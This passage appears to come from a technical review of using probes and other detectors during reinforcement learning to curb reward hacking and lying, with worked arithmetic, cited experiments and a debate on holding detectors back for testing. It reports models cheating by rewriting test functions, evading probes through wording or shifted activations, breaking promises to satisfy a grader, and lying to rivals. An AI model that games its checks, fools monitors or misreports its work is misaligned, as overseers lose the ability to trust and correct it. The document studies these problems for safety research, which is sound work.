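This rule also gives zero or negative reward to some honest correct answers, because z compares responses within a group and some will score above average even when none of them cheat. This did little harm when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole. The model solved 15.0% of the problems with the multiplier and 15.2% without it.

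### Filtering responses

With a filter, the detector decides which responses enter the update, and the reward of those that remain does not change. It may look as if the agent then has nothing to gain from the detector. But if k(y) is the probability that the filter keeps response y, the update follows the average of

k(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y),

so the filter weights every response's advantage. This is selection bias, since the agent learns from a sample that the detector chose.

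Suppose an agent uses a plain style and a showy style equally often. The plain style is right 80% of the time and the showy one 70%. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and the baseline is 0.5, so the average advantage is 0.3 for the plain style and 0.2 for the showy one. Without a filter, training favours the plain style. Now suppose a filter keeps every showy response but only a quarter of the plain ones. If dropped responses count as zero, the averages become 0.075 for the plain style and 0.2 for the showy one, and training favours the showy, less reliable style.

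On hard problems, the same filter can have the opposite effect. If responses in both styles are correct only 20% of the time, each style has an average advantage of −0.3. After filtering, the plain style has −0.075 and the showy style still has −0.3, so training moves towards the plain style, which the filter usually discards. A filter leaves the direction of the update unchanged only if its decisions are independent of the response, and such a filter only wastes data.

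Yeung and Ramaswamy tested a filter by sampling eight responses to each problem and training on the four that the probe scored highest. The first answer was right 59.8% of the time, not significantly better than the 58.3% without the filter. There was a clearer effect on the average number of answers per response, which fell from 1.83 to 0.91. They describe this as learning to commit early, but an average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

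### Penalties and filters against cheating

Filters have been tested more as a defence against reward hacking, where they discard responses that a monitor flags as cheating. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared filters with penalties, using three runs of each method. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for the right format and 3 for passing the tests. The model could pass by defining its own version of the test function. It tried this in 0.09% of responses before training. After 200 steps with no defence, it cheated on 79% of the test problems.

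The penalty was 3, enough to cancel the reward for passing. With a monitor that was always right, cheating stayed near 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under the filter. A probe prevented cheating in all three runs when used as a penalty, but failed in one when used as a filter. With a language model as the monitor, the filter failed in two of three runs. Across all monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four filtered runs and one penalized run.

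Surprisingly, cheating rose even under a perfect filter. *Steering RL Training* points to a related behaviour, in which the model solved the problem but also wrote its own test function. The filter kept those responses, so the habit could grow. Filtering itself may also contribute, because wrong honest answers lose probability whenever another response in the group does better, while discarded cheating responses are not penalised.

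When a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever that solution contained, whereas a filter only drops the solution. At equal monitor accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). With both methods, less accurate monitors were associated with worse coding performance.

A penalty can also be too small. In one run the monitor was right 90% of the time, so a cheat earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of

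0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A wrong honest answer earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged solutions more. Filters failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor came to flag more than half of all responses, and the few cheats it missed dominated the remaining responses.

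### A reversed recommendation

A year later the same researchers came to favour using probes as filters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each method ten times, training for 400 steps on the programming task. They had trained their 2025 probe on examples of the same loophole, but they trained the new standard probe on other datasets, as they would have to if nobody knew about the loophole in advance. When they used this probe as a penalty, most runs ended in cheating.

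The probe ran on the activations of the model being trained. The model first evaded it by learning to cheat in ways that the probe already scored low. Later the model's activations also shifted, so that the same response scored on average 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original. Fel and colleagues had found that rewarding a live detector's score damaged a probe no more than rewarding a frozen detector's score. Wong and colleagues show that a live detector can lose accuracy through shifting activations even when no gradient passes through it.

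Filtering with the probe removed the shift in activations but not the cheating, because the model could still learn from cheats that the probe missed. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often, but when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, since random errors give the model no pattern to learn. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, the probe outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, although its own accuracy during training was only 80%. Much of this difference probably comes from the two probes' training data, since a probe trained on the right loophole has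 fewer blind spots that matter.

The advice to filter has mixed support outside programming. Wong and colleagues combined filtering with a lower threshold and easier training problems in two other tasks. For medical questions, where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, the combination cut this behaviour by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. For short biographies, where the model learned to invent facts, it cut the behaviour by only 9 points, and the filter itself made results slightly worse. The probe caught only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared during training, which limited what either a filter or a penalty could do.

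Rewarding a probe's score can shift activations, but doesn't always. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that reward shaping with a linear probe kept cheating low in all three runs, while a direct penalty failed in one of three. After 720 steps, the probe still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses.

### Filtering before training, and checking without a probe

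A team can also filter data before reinforcement learning begins, when there is no agent to adapt to the filter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes removing every cheating example from the supervised fine-tuning data, after which cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The filtering used perfect knowledge of which examples were cheating, but only once and on a fixed set of texts. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) replaces that knowledge with a detector based on the model's internals. The trainer samples responses, keeps those with correct final answers, discards those the detector flags, and fine-tunes on the rest.

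A probe may be unnecessary when a program can check the task. In a July 2026 experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was given arithmetic problems and a grader with a planted bug. The grader would accept a wrong value that appeared in the prompt, and the model learned to copy it. A probe recognised the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with the value in the prompt caught all of them. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning. When the grader also required written steps, the model did the arithmetic and never learned to disguise a copied answer.

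This experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and the cheat was extremely crude. The result still suggests trying the simplest check of the output first. A probe is more useful where no such check exists, but that is also where a team will find it hardest to notice that the probe has failed.

### Putting the score in the baseline

A baseline is the safest place for a detector, because it can't change what the agent learns to prefer. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose giving response i the advantage

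Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average probe score of the other responses to the same prompt),

where rᵢ is the checking program's score.

To see why this leaves the expected update unchanged, call the subtracted average b. The trainer samples the responses independently, so b has nothing to do with which response yᵢ turned out to be. Its expected contribution to the update is therefore −E[b] times the average of ∇log π(yᵢ), and that average is zero:

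Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Here the sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Take a model with one adjustable number that gives answer X with probability 0.8 and answer Y with probability 0.2. Raising the number makes X more likely, and the derivatives of the log-probabilities are 0.2 for X and −0.8 for Y. Their probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and it stays 0 if both derivatives are multiplied by any b.

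The argument holds even if the probe is wrong, biased or easy to fool. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) relies on the same fact when it uses a deliberately biased estimate of the expected reward as its baseline. A baseline reduces noise if it predicts the reward closely and adds noise if it predicts it badly, so detectors of likely success suit this role. An honesty detector in the baseline would not make the agent more honest.

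The proof fails if a response's own score enters its baseline. The extra term is then −E[s(y) · ∇log π(y)], which is the policy gradient for lowering the expected score, so the trainer would in effect be using the reward r − s. With a correctness probe, this would push the agent towards answers that the probe scores as less likely to be correct.

Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for their baseline but did not test it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. They sampled two responses to each prompt and applied a linear probe to the model's activations on one response to predict the expected reward. They used that prediction as the baseline for the other response. They continued to update the probe during training, but computed each batch's baselines before updating the probe on that batch.

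On Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 when the baseline was the other response's reward. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the scores were 49.9 and 48.3. These gains are modest, but the method needs only two responses per prompt, while GRPO often uses eight or more, so each batch can cover more problems.

In a separate test on mathematics, Choi and colleagues also had the probe read the response whose advantage it helps to set, and the average score fell from 50.1 to 40.7. That version used one response per prompt, but this doesn't explain the full drop, because a version whose probe read only the prompt also used one response and scored 47.5.

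### Removing a concept without a reward

A concept direction can also shape training without producing a score at all. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction from the model's activations while the model learns from examples. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector h becomes

h − (h · d)d.

Later layers then receive nothing along d, so they can't learn to rely on it from the training examples. The training loss stays the same, and the model has no score to raise.

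Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) report CAFT's results on emergent misalignment in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. In their example, a 32-billion-parameter model that learns to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave such answers 4.0% of the time, excluding incoherent answers. One version of CAFT cut this to 0.5%, and another, which took its directions from a sparse autoencoder, cut it to 2.4%. The model also learned its intended task less well, writing insecure code in 84.8% and 87.3% of cases, against 93.9% without CAFT.

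Some of that loss may occur because the model also has legitimate uses for the direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore remove the part of each weight update that would strengthen the unwanted direction, and leave the activations alone. When they found the direction from labelled examples, harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They think the model had begun to represent the same trait along other directions. Their preferred method finds the direction without labels, from the weight changes in a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning. With this method, the model gave no harmful answers after three passes and kept 92.3% on the task.

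Blocking a direction is harder in reinforcement learning, where the reward for the unwanted behaviour remains. Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction from their agents' activations while the agents wrote responses, but left the reward unchanged. Phi-4-mini still cheated on 72.3% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 53.4%, roughly three times as often as with the multiplier.

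## Testing what the trained agent optimizes

In most of the runs described so far, the detector's score improved, but the researchers still had to find out why. Five tests can narrow down the explanation. Two, an independent measure of the concept and a control run, need planning before training starts. The other three need only the saved networks and some of their responses. As an example, a trainer might subtract a lie detector's score from the reward, so that a lower score looks like success.

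### Tracking the score against an independent measure

When the detector flags fewer answers, the agent may be lying less or may have learned to evade the detector. To find out which, the team draws a random sample of answers at regular intervals during training and has people, a program or another model judge which ones contain lies. Suppose 20% of answers contain a lie before training and the detector catches 80% of those, so it flags 16% of answers, ignoring false alarms. After 200 updates it flags 2%. If the judges now find lies in 2.5% of answers, the detector still catches 80% of them and the agent has become more honest. If they find lies in 15%, the detector catches only 13% of them and the agent has mostly learned to evade it.

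The sample has to include answers the detector did not flag, because those include the ones that evade it. It also has to be large enough. With 200 judged answers, a lie rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a drop from 20% to 17% could easily be chance. Repeating the measurement during training matters because the gap can appear partway through, as it did in Yeung and Ramaswamy's run.

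This test works only if the judge doesn't miss the same cases as the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's study, GPT-4o missed some of the same cases, so a person should read a few dozen responses from late in training in full.

### Comparing with a run that had no concept reward

A detector's score can change in a run that never rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which comes from population genetics. In its simplest form, for a small update of size η,

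change in average score ≈ η · Cov(A, c),

where A is a response's advantage, c is its score for some trait, and Cov is the covariance between them. Suppose four equally likely responses have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1 from the task reward alone, and a detector scores them 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The covariance is 0.2, so an update of size 0.1 raises the average score from 0.55 to about 0.57, although the detector played no part in the reward.

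The paper tested the equation on a small policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The equation closely tracked the trait's level over repeated updates. If no action displayed the trait, its level could not change, however strong the correlation.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a language model. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its share of the responses times its average advantage. A behaviour in 20% of responses with an average advantage of 0.1 therefore starts growing as fast as one in 2% of responses with an average advantage of 1. Together, these two quantities predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone. A short pilot run of a concept reward can therefore be misleading, because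 an evasive style that begins in one response per thousand gets almost no reinforcement at first, even if it earns the highest reward.

The control run should use the same starting model, data and number of updates, with λ set to zero, and both conditions need several random seeds. The difference between the conditions on the independent measure estimates the effect of the concept reward, and the difference in task reward estimates how much the concept reward reduces task performance. If resources allow, a third condition can shuffle the detector's scores among the responses in each group. Shuffling keeps the size and spread of the bonus but removes its link to the concept, so any remaining effect comes from the added noise.

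### Applying held-out detectors

A held-out detector can check far more responses than people can. If it still finds lies where the training detector no longer does, the agent has probably learned to evade the training detector. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because both may miss the same lies.

The held-out detector also has to suit the kind of lie it is meant to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same factual statements under two system prompts, one calling for honesty and one for deception. A probe trained with the standard pair of prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie. On questions from the MASK dataset, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Training with a pair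 of prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes on the same data they used to report the result. Probes trained on examples from the dataset itself did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A team should therefore first check its held-out detector on lies from its own task, ideally ones the judges found in the agent's responses, because a low score from an unchecked detector is very weak evidence that the agent isn't lying.

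A detector of a different type, trained on labels from a different source, is also less likely to share the training detector's weaknesses. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suspects that this matters more when the score is used as a reward. The commenter argues that backpropagation can exploit one probe's exact direction, whereas an agent that learns from rewards has to find something that probably fools other probes too. Nanda replied that nobody knows yet and that someone should run the experiment.

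### Retraining a detector and rescoring the same texts

If the old probe has stopped working, the team can train a new one on the final model's activations. In the language-model experiments described earlier, new probes usually worked, which means the models still encoded the concept.

Rescoring separates changes in what the agent writes from changes in how its network represents the text. Let Y₀ be a set of responses from the original model and Y₁ a set from the trained model. Let s₀ and s₁ be the average scores when the probe reads the original and the trained network. The total change is then

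s₁(Y₁) − s₀(Y₀) = [s₀(Y₁) − s₀(Y₀)] + [s₁(Y₁) − s₀(Y₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new texts, and the second is the effect of the new activations. Suppose the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.15, and the trained model's responses score 0.40 under the original network. The new texts then account for 0.20 of the fall and the new activations for 0.25.

The 0.20 may come from greater honesty or from evasive wording, and only the independent measure can show which. The 0.25 may include ordinary drift, so the team should also rescore the same texts with the control run's network. If the detector is frozen, the second bracket is always zero and the test is unnecessary.

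The table combines the results for a penalty on an unwanted concept. In every row, the training detector's score has fallen.

| Independent measure of the concept | Other results | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls further than in the control run | Held-out detectors agree; the same texts keep their scores | The agent learned to avoid the behaviour |
| Falls equally in the control run | The detector's score falls there too | Ordinary training caused the change |
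| Falls further than in the control run | Task reward is well below the control run's | The agent is trading the task for the concept, which is a defect in a hint and a cost to weigh in a goal |
| Does not fall | The same texts keep their scores | Evasion through wording |
| Does not fall | The same texts score lower on the trained network, but not on the control run's; a new probe works | Evasion through shifted activations |
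| Does not fall | The same texts score lower on the trained network; a new probe fails too | The concept has become harder to read, or the new probe's training data are unsuitable |

Real results may combine several rows.

### Why a failing probe need not mean hidden knowledge

The last row is the easiest to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the choice of training examples can make a truth probe fail on a model that lies, so the failure alone is not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

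In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In all of them the true bit equals the answer the model should give, so the probe could be tracking either one, and no amount of further ally data would settle which. With a rival the two are opposites. A probe that tracks the expected answer therefore ranks those conversations backwards, and for any probe

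AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the expected answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs when tested for the truth in rival conversations. By the equation, they detected the expected answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. These probes also had twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much this helped.

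Retraining a probe for every checkpoint or prompt adds another source of error. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a system prompt without changing its weights. Probes retrained on ally conversations for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, a spread that could be mistaken for a large change in the model. A single probe, trained once on another version, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

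Keeping the old probe isn't always better. In a second task, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes carried over from the first task scored as low as 0.282, while new ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds.

A probe can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. When Jayabahu added the truth direction to the trained Gemma's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. The second task is some evidence against that, because the bit became readable only in later layers, but no model in that task lied reliably.

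Teams should train any new probe on honest and dishonest responses together. This requires labelled lies from the agent, which a team might not have, but the judges who supplied the independent measure will have collected some.

### Whether the model pursues reward itself

An agent could pass all these tests and still be honest only because it expects honesty to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A grader here is any process that scores the model, so a concept detector that supplies a reward would count.

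The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote ordinary programs, and the measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards them) − (rate if the grader rewards loops).

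A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with the users'. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model might discount the statement or detect that it is being tested.

The test must give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because in early trials with one belief at a time, models assumed that everyone wanted the same thing. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

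Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. In another evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to require that tool. One version of the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other version swapped these preferences.

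| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns is more informative than the rates themselves. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

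*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a test of its method in which the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured that authority. The summary also covers two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, and far less in the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood considered weaker at cheating.

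The trend may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post from 4 December 2026, reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ.

A team could adapt the method to an honesty reward. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that the scoring system rewards candid reports while users only want finished work. The other would learn that users want candid reports while the scoring system only rewards finished work. If the first copy is more candid, the agent has learned to please a scorer. The control run's model needs the same test, because o3 became more sensitive to its grader without any concept reward. The result would apply only to the kinds of tasks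 tested, and a small gap between the copies could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

### One strategy for many tasks

Training a model on more varied tasks, a common way to stop it from relying on a shortcut, may not work against reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances.

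A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% with each update in which it helps, and training lasts 2,000 updates. If all the updates come from one task, a skill specific to that task and a general strategy of seeking reward both grow by the same factor, so whichever started out more common stays ahead. If the updates are split evenly across 100 tasks, each specific skill gets 20 updates and grows by a factor of 1.2, while the general strategy gets all 2,000 and grows by a factor of about 440 million, enough to overtake skills that began a million times more common. This overstates the effect because it assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between tasks and that specific skills don't transfer at all. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training likewise lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is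 at the start.

None of these works tested concept rewards, so applying their findings to concept rewards is conjecture. If a team uses one honesty detector across thousands of tasks, the agent can earn reward on all of them either by being honest or by writing in whatever way the detector scores as honest. Adding tasks makes tricks that work on only a few of them less useful, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer honesty to a style that fools the detector on every task. To separate the two, training must include some cases where the detector is wrong about honesty and the reward includes another check that catches the error. Højmark and colleagues warn that even this could fail against a reward-seeker, which would anticipate the other check and satisfy it too.

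An easy test is to leave the concept reward out of some tasks and measure honesty on them. If honesty improves only on the tasks with the reward, the agent has learned which tasks those are. Improvement on all tasks is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that can't tell the tasks apart would also improve on all of them.

### The dispute over which detectors to hold back

Held-out detectors are useful only if they are kept out of training, and researchers disagree about how much interpretability tooling to hold back. The strictest view is that no interpretability tool should be used in training. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that penalising the thoughts a detector flags produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* quotes him: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought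 optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz made the same objection in 2025.

In a February 2026 post, Nanda replies that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat its internals differently, so experiments are needed to measure how much damage training on them does. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as the final test: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

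A commenter on the post answered that outputs and internals do differ in what a team can still check after training on them. After training on outputs, the team can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If it trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it has nothing deeper to check. On this view, the team needs a held-out detector that it has good reason to believe the training did not compromise. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until somebody proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

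Nanda replied that a model's internals can be read in more than one way. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. Outside researchers should also be able to show easily that a method causes concealment. Nanda thinks it is harder to show that the broken tool had been useful.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more ambitious use of interpretability, which is to choose what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Analyzing the update shows which internal features each example would strengthen, so the trainer could keep the mathematics and reject the slang. Deleting the slang directions from the update fails because the model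 still learns the slang another way.

In its essay, Goodfire acknowledges the conflict with testing and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to run quickly and with little compute, whereas a test before release can use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run. It also concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent two sets of tools can be. For example, a second linear tool held back for testing might well have missed the nonlinear code in Fel and colleagues' toy network too.

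*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post in favour of training on interpretability, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that the ratio of real improvement to concealment depends on the method. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 responses as cheating, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. In the comments, the post's author ranks the methods from riskiest to safest: backpropagating through the probe, rewarding a live probe's score, rewarding a frozen copy's score, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires.

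The argument about the 32 responses applies better to the start of training than to the end. Suppose half of all responses cheat, and the probe catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. Then 95% of the unflagged responses are honest, and the other 5% are cheats that the probe misses. These cheats remain after training has removed the ones the probe catches. If they also earn more task reward than honest work, training will make them more common. Wong and colleagues' agents similarly learned to cheat in ways that their probe scored low.

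Another commenter offers a simple way to compare training on a detector with holding it back for testing. Suppose a newly trained model is aligned with probability a, misaligned and caught with probability k, or misaligned and uncaught with probability u. If a company holds the detector back and trains a new model whenever the detector catches one, the model it eventually releases is misaligned with probability u/(1 − k). With a = 0.6, k = 0.3 and u = 0.1, that is about 14%. If the company instead trains on the detector, suppose a fraction f of the models it would have caught become misaligned models it misses, and the rest become aligned. The risk is then u + fk, which is lower than the risk from holding the detector back only if f is below u/(1 − k), or about 14% in this example.

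According to the post, the formula is wrong to treat whole models as the unit, because a single model behaves well at some times and badly at others. The formula also assumes that each new attempt is independent and that the company can afford to repeat its training. It is mainly useful for showing that a detector has value when kept out of training, and that training on it is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds that value.

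Held-out detectors also become less reliable as tests when a team repeatedly uses them to choose between models. If a badly behaved model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and a team tries 20 such models and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This selection exploits the detector's errors even though no gradient or reward came from the detector. One commenter therefore suggests training on a detector at the end, once it is no longer useful as a test.

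A team can also use a detector during training without including its score in the reward, so the agent has no incentive to evade it. A commenter describes monitoring a detector for cheating and stopping the run when its score rises. The team then finds and fixes the training tasks that rewarded cheating, and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. However, a cheat that the detector misses would persist through every restart, so the team would still need people to read a random sample of the agent's work.
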